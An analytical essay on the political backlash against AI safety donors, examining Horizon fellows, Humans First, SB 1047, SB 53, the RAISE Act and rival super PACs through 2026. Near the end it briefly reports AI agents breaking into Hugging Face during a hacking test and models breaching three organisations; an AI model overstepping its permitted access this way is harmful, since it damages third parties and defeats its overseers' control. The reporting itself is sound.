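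Renee Spaziani, who helped organise a protest in New Jersey, first heard of the event through a Facebook advertisement. She knew nothing about Kremer until a journalist told her that day. She said in Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* that her concern was a data centre. The term "astroturf", meaning fake grassroots campaigning, only partly describes this case, because the campaign was organised but Spaziani had a grievance of her own.

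Safety-linked groups have since repeated the behaviour that made Humans First vulnerable. In late August 2026 a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign for student walkouts at more than 100 colleges and offered organisers $2,000 a week. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that a campaign strategist also works for the Center for AI Safety and that Irreplaceable's website names no donors. Calls for openness have also come from sympathisers, as in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

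### From the donors to the whole movement

In September 2026 opponents extended their attacks from safety funding to the beliefs of effective altruism. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. The Defense Department answered with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026)). Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. In a memo, the White House accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", a reference to its work on animal welfare (AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026)).

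Critics continued to raise funding. Pirate Wires (2026) warned that AI employees would soon have well over $100 billion for philanthropy once OpenAI and Anthropic went public. This argument doesn't depend on a foundation secretly coordinating the network, because the suspected network now consists of the companies' own staff.

### "Structurally power-seeking"

Some people close to the safety movement think it partly brought these attacks on itself. Richard Ngo, whose 2024 essay was discussed earlier, wrote that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its actions tend to increase its power, whatever its members want. He pointed to its large-scale fundraising, its pursuit of influence in governments and companies, its recruitment of students, and its tendency to favour people who share its concerns when giving out jobs and grants.

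Ngo accepted that every campaign does some of this. But he thought the safety community did more of it than most advocacy groups because its members judge actions by their results, believe time is short, and concentrate on elites who share their motives.

Selfish and unselfish movements both ask for money, access and authority, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a movement wants power for good reasons. Ngo argued that people therefore judge a proposal more by how it would shift the balance of power than by the stated reasons for it. On this account, criticism of billionaire philanthropy, suspicious journalism and the growth of an accelerationist movement were defences against a bid for power.

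This partly explains the reaction to the Horizon fellows. Moskovitz and Levine replied mainly that nobody was making money, which did little to answer objections to one donor having so much say. Ngo advised safety advocates to inform the public, build protections against concentrated power, and care more about whether officials were competent than whether they already worried about AI. He also told them to stop thinking it was their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because that attitude leads people to try to control others.

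Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote this. Readers complained that his employer was seeking more power than any advocacy group and would benefit from a weaker safety movement. He added a disclosure and argued that people were already wary of powerful companies. Others asked how he knew that AI safety groups sought power more than the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, or other movements that want to reorganise society. He based the comparison on features he thought set AI safety apart, not on measurements.

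One commenter said environmentalists faced a backlash because they made polluters pay for damage, which polluters would resent no matter who did it. Another agreed that some backlash was unavoidable but thought the most strident campaigners had made it worse by demanding small gains at a high perceived cost. Such campaigners can also make a rule itself more objectionable by asking for too much.

### The dispute over e/acc

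Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was the hardest of Ngo's examples to settle. He thought safety advocates had helped unite the movement by attacking open models, which he called a "massive own goal". He thought this might lead to a Trump White House strongly opposed to AI regulation, because e/acc had significant links to Trump's supporters.

His critics said that e/acc was mainly about speeding up technological progress, so its followers would have clashed with any group that wanted to slow AI development, even if nobody in that group had ever criticised open models. One commenter thought it extremely likely that the movement would have turned against regulation anyway.

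Ngo replied that a collection of anonymous Twitter accounts is very different from an organised political force, and that a movement forms more easily when it has an enemy. He had seen e/acc flags that adapted the slogan "come and take it" to computer chips, in response to proposals for governing access to computing power. He also knew principled libertarians who did not care about online memes but had moved towards the movement because of SB 1047. He argued that Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for innovation could have gone elsewhere, perhaps towards a politician such as Vivek Ramaswamy, who opposed regulation in general and had no strong views on AI.

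When a commenter asked for more evidence that AI safety had caused the change, Ngo said that "no legible evidence" came to mind. He was relying on knowing people on both sides. That makes him a useful witness, but his friends' reasons for joining may not be typical, and people tend to explain their politics by citing an opponent's latest offence.

Ngo's critics also had little evidence. They could show that e/acc's beliefs conflicted with AI regulation, but many people hold strong beliefs and never organise. In practice, the two sides disagreed about how long opponents would have taken to organise. One critic suggested that any specific proposal would eventually have given opponents something to organise against. Ngo responded by suggesting narrower proposals, for example ones that left out open-source developers if large companies seemed much more likely to cause a disaster.

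Little of this depended on who funded safety advocacy. The flags and the libertarians' conversions were reactions to policies. A professor with no grants who proposed the same limits on computing power would have annoyed the same people. The money matters to the e/acc case only as far as it made such proposals more common or better known.

### A target with few Republican friends

Leicht offered a reason for the attacks that had little to do with the donors' conduct. He was puzzled that Sacks concentrated on effective altruists, who are among the most pro-technology of his critics, and said much less against people who wanted to protect jobs or children from AI. He thought people underrated the explanation that there were "no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators". If Sacks had been as dismissive of worries about employment or children's mental health, he would have started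 a fight with powerful Republicans. Safety advocates were outside the Republican coalition, so he could attack them without that risk.

Leicht thought this was only part of the explanation. He also mentioned old quarrels within Silicon Valley and "genuine mistakes, overreaches and hasty political alignments" by the safety movement.

His argument helps explain how opponents treated Humans First. Once a safety-funded group had recruited Kremer and Allen, opponents could no longer treat safety advocates as outsiders to Republican politics. Schachtel and Sacks therefore tried to show that the group was not really conservative. The incorporation records helped them do this, but would have been much less useful if the group had published its origins at the start.

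Leicht's point also supports both sides of the argument about blame. Opponents chose safety advocates partly because attacking them carried little political risk, which suggests that they would otherwise have found another easy target. But the risk was low because the movement had spent years among academics, technologists and Democratic officials and had few Republican friends. Levine's view that opponents would have attacked EA regardless tends to obscure the fact that donors could have changed this by funding different people.

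The sums involved give some support to the complaint that journalists treat industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as sinister. Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Horizon's first group of fellows received nearly $3 million in funding. The comparison is rough, since the lobbying covered many subjects besides AI and the fellowship figure excludes the much larger grants to think tanks.

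Reporters also investigated industry funding. Two months after the article about Horizon, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six AI fellows in Congress whose programme at the American Association for the Advancement of Science had substantial support from technology companies. A passage reposted on the forum belfry.rip names Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. These fellows did much the same work as Horizon's, with funding from companies that had a direct interest in AI law.

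Sludge (2026) reported that a nonprofit full of lobbyists for companies such as OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had sent congressional staff on trips to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, found that another industry nonprofit had flown a dozen aides to Austin to meet companies lobbying for preemption.

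Coverage of the industry produced no equivalent of the label "Doomer Industrial Complex". Readers already expect companies to lobby for profit, but they are more interested in a billionaire who says he is trying to save humanity. Evidence of the donors' influence was more newsworthy because they wanted to be seen as disinterested.

### Other stories opponents could have told

Opponents have had many arguments against AI rules that do not mention donors, and some predate the Politico investigation. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen warned that China could win the race for AI. He also accused "a small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" of trying to impose their values on AI, according to a Fortune report on the essay (2023). He urged readers not to let "the thought police suppress A.I." Almost three years later, Sacks made a similar accusation when he described Humans First as a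 censorship power play.

| Message | Earlier or prominent use | Does it need the safety donors? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules will slow innovation | European trade association, 2020 | No |
| Licences will create a cartel | Andreessen, June 2023 | No, since Altman had asked for licences |
| Partisans want to censor AI | Andreessen, June 2023 | No |
| China will overtake the United States | Andreessen, June 2023; Sacks, 2025 | No |
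| Start-ups cannot follow fifty sets of state rules | Supporters of preemption, 2025 | No |
| The rules come from Biden | Republicans, after October 2023 | Partly, since RAND reportedly helped with his order |
| A billionaire is placing his people in government | Politico, October 2023 | Yes |

Most of these messages object to a policy, but the one about billionaires discredits the people who support it, which is useful when the policy is popular or hard to understand. A legislator who hears that a bill would help China may ask an expert whether that is true, but the answer will not help much if the legislator already believes that the expert works for a billionaire donor.

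Without the donors, opponents would have had weaker material for this kind of attack. They could still have pointed to Altman or Anthropic, or called academics censors, but none of these targets had placed staff in the offices of the senators writing AI bills. Opponents would also have found it harder to connect Anthropic, a think tank and a protest group in New Jersey to one another.

The China argument is probably the best substitute for attacks on safety donors because it gives opponents an enemy as well as an objection. Sacks said in October 2025 that China was America's chief competitor in AI and had the talent and resources to beat the United States, and the Trump administration used the same argument against effective altruism in 2026. Opponents can also use it against any rule, whoever wrote it. Since they so often made this argument alongside the attacks on donors, they presumably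 thought the attacks added something.

### Whether the story persuades anyone

For most of this period, the general public had probably never heard of the people involved. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the effective altruism movement, surveyed American adults in 2022 and estimated that about 7 per cent had heard of effective altruism and less than 3 per cent both had heard of it and showed some understanding of the term. The collapse of FTX later that year made the movement better known, and the White House attacks have done so again. In November 2026, AFP described it as once little known outside the technology world and some academic and political circles.

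The attacks of 2026 have not made Americans less worried about AI. Forlini reports a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign. Worry might have risen further without the attacks, so the poll doesn't show that they failed. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were also issuing warnings at the time, and theirs were presumably harder to dismiss than a foundation's.

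Experiments on political advertising give some reason to take the story seriously. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack advertisement from an unfamiliar group and told some of them about the group's donors. Their results suggest that voters may discount an advertisement once they know about the financial interests behind it. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that attack advertisements from unknown groups worked better than those from candidates, and that disclosing the groups' donors removed the advantage.

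Groups whose names don't show who funds them, such as "Humans First" and "Horizon Institute for Public Service", may be especially exposed to this effect, as may trade associations and industry nonprofits with similarly vague names. But the experiments measured ordinary people's reactions to a single advertisement about a candidate. A congressional aide may react differently to learning that a billionaire paid for a think tank's report on AI, because aides assume that somebody paid for almost everything they read.

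Among politicians, the backlash against safety funding is hard to separate from ordinary lobbying. In 2023 the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu said that AI had "freaked out" even him, and he called for rules to prevent several frightening scenarios. A year later he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced models. By then IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch were all supporting a campaign against such rules. Lieu's stated doubts were about the evidence of danger, and he could have reached them without considering Open Philanthropy.

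## Three bills backed by safety groups and how industry received them

If opponents react mainly to the people behind a bill, a mild bill from safety groups should meet about as much resistance as a strict one. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and two later laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, allow a rough test. Overlapping groups campaigned for all three, and the later laws require much less of AI companies.

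### Who was behind SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. He had been going to "AI salons" in the city, where researchers, founders and activists discussed the technology. Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped shape it and campaigned for it. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which does the lobbying for the Center for AI Safety, a grantee of Open Philanthropy. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group from outside the safety movement, which contributed a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups.

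Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, credits the three sponsors with many of the bill's details. Wiener might have written an AI bill without them, but it would probably have been a different one.

In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed 39 organisations in favour of the bill. Many came from the safety field, including Redwood Research and student groups at Harvard and MIT, although a large union and the Latino Community Foundation also signed. The 19 registered opponents were nearly all business associations. They included a group for petrol stations and convenience stores, the California Land Title Association, and the Flasher Barricade Association, a roadwork safety trade group. None of their members was likely to train a frontier model. Business lobbies often sign on to support one another, so these signatures are weak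 evidence of how strongly each group felt, but they do show that a large coalition was available to oppose the bill, whoever had sponsored it.

### What the bill required

The June version of the bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The computing threshold was roughly ten times what the best models of the day had used, so no existing model qualified. The bill also covered anyone who gave such a model a very large amount of further training, known as fine-tuning.

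The bill required a developer to write a safety plan, test its model, keep the ability to shut it down and report dangerous incidents within 72 hours. From 2028 the developer would also need a certificate from an outside auditor. It could not release a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that the model committed on its own. Cloud computing companies had to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train such a model.

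California's attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one.

Large developers had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models for dangerous abilities. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited this promise against opponents who called the testing duties unworkable. The cost of testing therefore can't explain much of the largest companies' resistance. SB 1047 would have let a state official decide whether a company's tests were good enough and sue the company if they were not.

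### How accurate the objections were

Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quotes a letter from Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, saying that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California.

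But perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Senator Wiener called the claim a scare tactic and said that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions were not perjury. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that he was "generally correct" that the crime requires purposeful conduct. The firm instead objected that executives would have to swear to vague estimates of risk and would hire lawyers to list every conceivable danger. That is a reasonable complaint about the clause, but it is much less alarming than what Y Combinator had told founders.

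The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill put developers in a "catch-22" because they had to certify a model as safe before training it, but could not test it until they had trained it. This misread the bill, which only asked developers to determine whether they could give such an assurance. Those who couldn't were still allowed to train the model with safeguards in place. Still, the Assembly committee found the provision confusing and removed it.

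Wiener said that the $100 million threshold exempted start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz answered that several of its companies had raised more than that, but the threshold applied to the computing cost of one model, not to money raised from investors. The firm also counted at least three existing models above the bill's fine-tuning threshold, but that threshold did not apply to them because they had been trained from scratch. The firm was right that the June text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Legislators added one in August.

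The open-model objection had more substance than Wiener's reply suggested. Opponents described the shutdown requirement as a "kill switch" that would make it impossible to publish model weights. That fear was misplaced, because the June text counted a downloaded copy as a "derivative" and required developers to shut down only the derivatives they controlled. But the original developer remained responsible for dangerous behaviour that other people introduced by fine-tuning, until the fine-tuning used nearly a third of the computing power that made a model count as covered. The committee, which backed the bill, doubted that any developer could guarantee against such changes. Using leaked figures for GPT-4 and OpenAI's guidance, it estimated that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) could begin to change the behaviour of a model trained on 13 trillion.

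Supporters made mistakes too. Wiener wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. The committee's summary shows that the attorney general could seek civil penalties for a violation even if no catastrophe had occurred.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, later named liability as his main reason for calling SB 1047 the worst AI bill in the country. He told Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation*, that the bill broke with 30 to 40 years of software policy. Wiener answered that people harmed by any product, including an AI model, could already sue its maker. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts usually shield software companies from negligence claims. The ruling it cited concerns purely financial losses between parties to a contract, so it offers little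 defense against a lawsuit over mass casualties.

### How often opponents mentioned the funders

Thirteen letters and public statements give a fair idea of what opponents chose to put in writing.

- Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI (2024), Meta and Google each wrote to legislators. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) quotes the letters from Meta and Google.
- Y Combinator's letter had the support of about 140 start-ups.
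- Mozilla expressed concern jointly with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which also work on open models.
- Business and free-market groups supplied six more: the California Chamber of Commerce for a coalition, Chamber of Progress, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047*, NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) on behalf of venture capital firms, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) with seven other groups, and R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*.
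- A website collected signatures for an *Open Letter* asking for a veto.

| Argument | Opponents who made it, at least | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to innovation or California's economy | 11 | Google, NVCA |
| Harm to open models | 6 | Meta, Mozilla |
| Liability or perjury | 4 | Y Combinator, Chamber of Progress |
| Compliance costs | 3 | NetChoice, California Chamber of Commerce |
| Regulation belongs at federal level | 3 | OpenAI, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |

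Nine of the 13 opponents cited concerns about costs, liability or open models. Neither Andreessen Horowitz, in a 14-page letter, nor OpenAI mentioned the sponsors' funding. Reporters and legislative staff quoted many objections from the other opponents, none of them about that funding. These counts are minimums, since opponents may have made other points in the same letters or in private.

On social media, critics attacked the funding of the bill's supporters. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, mocked effective altruism in reply to a list of supporters that identified groups with funding from Jaan Tallinn. Critics also accused Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, of a conflict of interest because he held a stake in an AI company. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave up equity worth about $20 million.

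Opponents accused the bill's supporters of helping large companies, an argument that did not depend on who funded those supporters. Chamber of Progress warned that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players", and Andreessen Horowitz said it would benefit big technology companies at the expense of entrepreneurs. The accusation became harder to believe when Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, although it could still have hurt small firms more than large ones.

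### A softer bill and the same opponents

In August 2024 legislators weakened SB 1047, while its sponsors stayed the same. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The amendments replaced the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with a nine-member board and removed the threat of perjury charges. The attorney general could seek civil penalties only after a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for most of these changes, though it failed to get weaker whistleblower protection or an end to the identity checks on cloud customers.

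The changes won over some critics. Anthropic gave the amended bill qualified support, and Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the bill, called the new version very reasonable. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Google, Meta, OpenAI and the trade associations still vigorously opposed it. OpenAI sent its letter on 21 August, six days after the amendments became public. Two days later the business coalition wrote again, complaining that the bill's effects went "far beyond “Big Tech”", in a letter published by CCIA (2024), one of its members.

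The bill became milder within a week, under the same sponsors, but most of the organised opposition continued. This counts against the idea that opposition depends on how burdensome a rule is. However, the bill still included liability, the clause investors disliked most. Opponents also had little reason to settle, because the legislative session was about to end and they hoped Newsom would veto the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had already asked him to.

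OpenAI objected mainly to the bill being a state law, rather than to its contents. It wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models, because weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security, and thought states should deal with issues such as deepfakes and biased hiring. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenged the company to say whether it would support an identical federal law.

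### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Californians favoured it by 62 per cent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered how people used a system, and that rules should rest on better evidence about what AI could do. He did not mention the bill's sponsors or their funding.

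Newsom's wish to regulate uses came from the industry's arguments, but hardly any opponent had wanted stricter treatment of small models. Astral Codex Ten therefore doubted that these were his real reasons and pointed to Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill and had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall vote. This is a supporter's guess, but if it is right, the bill failed because of an old political friendship in which safety philanthropy played no part.

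### SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise him on frontier models, and Wiener used the group's recommendations for SB 53. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project, a newer safety group. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Encode said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments.

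SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety plans and issue reports on new models. Developers must tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days, or alert law enforcement within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. They may not punish employees who report serious risks. The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law doesn't bar the release of a risky model, require a shutdown capability or create liability for a catastrophe. Before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company with the heaviest duties.

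Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI asked him to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted federal or European arrangements. After he signed, OpenAI and Meta welcomed the law. Business groups opposed the bill to the end, and Andreessen Horowitz complained that it still regulated how companies develop models and would help the biggest companies.

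### The RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when first proposed. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it, and opponents later attacked Bores during his campaign for Congress. Nathan Calvin worked on the bill for Encode. He had earlier argued for SB 1047 at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, when KQED quoted him as saying that people didn't need to believe in killer robots to support that bill.

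The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Investors and trade groups objected. Anthropic took no position, and Jack Clark worried publicly that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies.

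Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. It cuts the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it no longer bars the release of risky models, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the amended act while asking for a federal standard.

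| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-linked backers | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice | Encode, Secure AI Project | Encode |
| Main duties | Safety plan, tests, shutdown capability, audits | Publish safety plan, report incidents | Publish safety plan, report incidents |
| Ban on releasing risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
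| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted alternatives, then welcomed it | Welcomed it |
| Anthropic | Qualified support | Endorsed | Welcomed it |
| Outcome | Vetoed | In force | In force from January 2027 |

### Did milder rules draw milder opposition?

Two large AI developers, OpenAI and Meta, fought SB 1047 but accepted SB 53, although safety groups backed both bills. If the companies had mainly objected to the groups' funders, they would have had the same reason to fight both.

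Investors and trade associations changed much less, and the wider campaign against AI rules grew while the bills were getting milder. The super PAC network Leading the Future launched when SB 53 was close to passing, and David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture about two weeks after Newsom signed it. The burden of a rule predicts fairly well whether a large developer will fight it, but predicts poorly how loudly other opponents will attack the people behind it.

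The developers may have softened for other reasons. Wiener and the sponsors had learned how to get a bill past Newsom. In 2024 start-up founders complained that the bill had taken them by surprise. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes one, Chris Lengerich, who spoke to Wiener's office early, felt ignored and decided to campaign in public. Better consultation might have reduced opposition even to an equally strict bill.

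Reputation may have mattered too. By 2025 the leading developers had promised at an international summit to publish safety plans, and a company that fought a law requiring it to keep that promise would have looked insincere. The law also placed little burden on these companies, so it is hard to separate the effect of reputation from that of the law's mildness.

Companies may also have accepted SB 53 because they feared something worse. After the SB 1047 veto, some supporters warned that the next bill would come from people much more hostile to technology, and one suggested an alliance with unions and campaigners against disinformation. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* quoted a policy expert who expected other states to copy SB 1047. In July 2025 the Senate refused to block state laws, so companies could no longer count on avoiding state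 rules. Safety donors' support for SB 1047 provoked a fight with industry, but it may also have made SB 53 easier to accept by raising the prospect of another such bill.

### OpenAI's 2026 position and the rogue agents

The largest developers went further in supporting regulation in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic backed California's SB 813. In its original 2025 form, the bill would have let private bodies certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, a benefit SB 1047 did not offer. Illinois legislators took up an AI bill, SB 315. Reuters reported that on 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

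That call is a smaller change than it appears, because OpenAI had already said in 2024 that it wanted federal rules, and a national law could also preempt state laws, as the company wants. Its 2026 position partly answers the LessWrong challenge, although a company can support mandatory rules in general and still fight the liability clause in a particular bill.

The timing makes OpenAI's call very weak evidence about the donors. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The companies may have concluded that the danger was greater than they had thought. They may equally have wanted to repair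 their reputations, bind competitors to the same precautions they now had to take, or influence a law that Congress seemed more likely to pass.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are more reliable evidence because Newsom and Hochul signed them before these incidents. After July 2026, legislators had a reason to regulate frontier AI that did not depend on safety philanthropy. In the earlier worked example, this raises the chance of a bill without the donors. The incidents may also have changed how hard companies would fight a bill.

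---

*Note for the editor: the details of SB 53's final amendments, the RAISE Act, SB 813 and the 2026 events come from outside this section's supplied pages and need checking before publication.*

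## Election spending by both sides in 2025 and 2026

Election spending can help show which side organised first and whether one side's money provoked the other's, because a $100 million super PAC takes planning and its founders usually explain its purpose. Some of the investors behind Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC network, had already paid for a similar campaign for cryptocurrency, whose critics had no funder like Open Philanthropy.

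### Fairshake

Cryptocurrency companies and investors started the super PAC Fairshake in 2023. Its largest donors were the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple, and Andreessen Horowitz, which owned stakes in many crypto start-ups. The donors wanted lenient federal rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was suing Coinbase and Ripple at the time.

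Sledge (2026) describes Fairshake's method in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Fairshake raised a huge sum, spent it against candidates who opposed the rules its donors wanted, and gave money to actual or potential allies in both parties. In early 2024 it spent about $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, who lost in the primary. The advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency. That autumn it spent about $40 million in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator and crypto sceptic, lost his seat. It spent nearly $200 million over the cycle, according to a MarketWatch report carried by the Greek business site Newmoney.

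Fairshake may not have changed either result. Porter finished far behind two rivals, and Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points. But politicians concluded that opposing crypto was politically risky, and in July 2025 Congress passed the industry's first major federal law.

Fairshake is the best evidence that Andreessen Horowitz would pay for an election campaign against regulation without being provoked by safety philanthropy. The firm's financial stake and hostile regulators were reason enough. Josh Vlasto, a former Fairshake spokesperson, runs Leading the Future with the Republican strategist Zac Moffatt, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* in the newsletter HR NEWS (2026).

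### Leading the Future's money

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its main committee funds Think Big, which campaigns in Democratic races, and American Mission, which campaigns in Republican ones. A nonprofit called Build American AI runs policy advertisements and does not have to name its donors.

The network opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and says it wants a national framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). In practice that means preemption, which Stan (2026) describes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* as the consistent demand of the industry's super PACs.

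Reports of how much the network raised vary from $50 million to $125 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Sum | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than $100M | Commitments at the launch in August 2025 |
| $125M | The network's own total for the second half of 2025 |
| $70M | Cash the network said it had at the start of 2026 |
| $50.3M | The main committee's receipts in 2025, from its election filing |
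| About $75M | Gifts by October 2026 from the Brockmans, Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm |

The two lower totals are consistent. In 2025, Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, which accounts for nearly all of the $50.3 million. The Andreessen Horowitz side later gave another $25 million, bringing the total to about $75 million.

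The $125 million is harder to explain. If the network's claim of $70 million in cash was accurate, at least $20 million must have been held outside its main committee, which had raised only $50.3 million. The $125 million probably included promised gifts and money for the nonprofit. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, attributes the whole amount to election filings, but the gifts that other reporters itemise come to about $75 million. The spending also fits the $75 million figure. By late October the main committee had spent about $52 million, and the network finished the campaign with just over $20 million left.

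### Public First Action and the safety donors

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action to counter Leading the Future, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* It launched its super PACs months after its rival and copied the structure, with Jobs and Democracy supporting Democrats and Defending Our Values supporting Republicans. It supports state AI laws and opposes freezing them unless Congress passes adequate federal safeguards.

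Public First Action has raised $80 million by Scripps News's count, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's money on elections. By Koltai's figures, Public First Action has given about $24 million to its three super PACs, which the $40 million from other donors could cover. But Anthropic's money can pay for other work, which lets the group spend more of the other donors' money on campaigns. The restriction therefore limits Anthropic's influence on the races less than it seems to.

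Public First Action does not have to name those other donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of their $40 million came from people who also fund AI safety research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PACs.

Other safety donors arrived later. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported on 14 October that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million in the 2026 cycle. The donors include researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds heavily. The total also covers Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers and teachers' unions, which had raised $11.7 million.

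| Source of money | For light regulation | For stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Andreessen Horowitz, part of a joint $50M with its founders | Anthropic, $40M, not for use in elections |
| Individuals | The Brockmans, $25M; Andreessen and Horowitz | Amodei, $1M; AI researchers; others undisclosed |
| Unions | None reported | Teachers' unions, through Guardrails Alliance |
| Foundations | None reported | None reported in the races themselves |

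The last row is empty partly because American tax law forbids charitable foundations to support or oppose candidates. The foundations contributed indirectly, by paying for many of the groups whose networks the new donors joined. A researcher's personal donation may also come from a salary that a safety foundation pays. But most of the election money on this side came from an AI company, its employees and other rich individuals, so it would be wrong to count the $48 million as more Open Philanthropy spending.

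### The primary against Alex Bores

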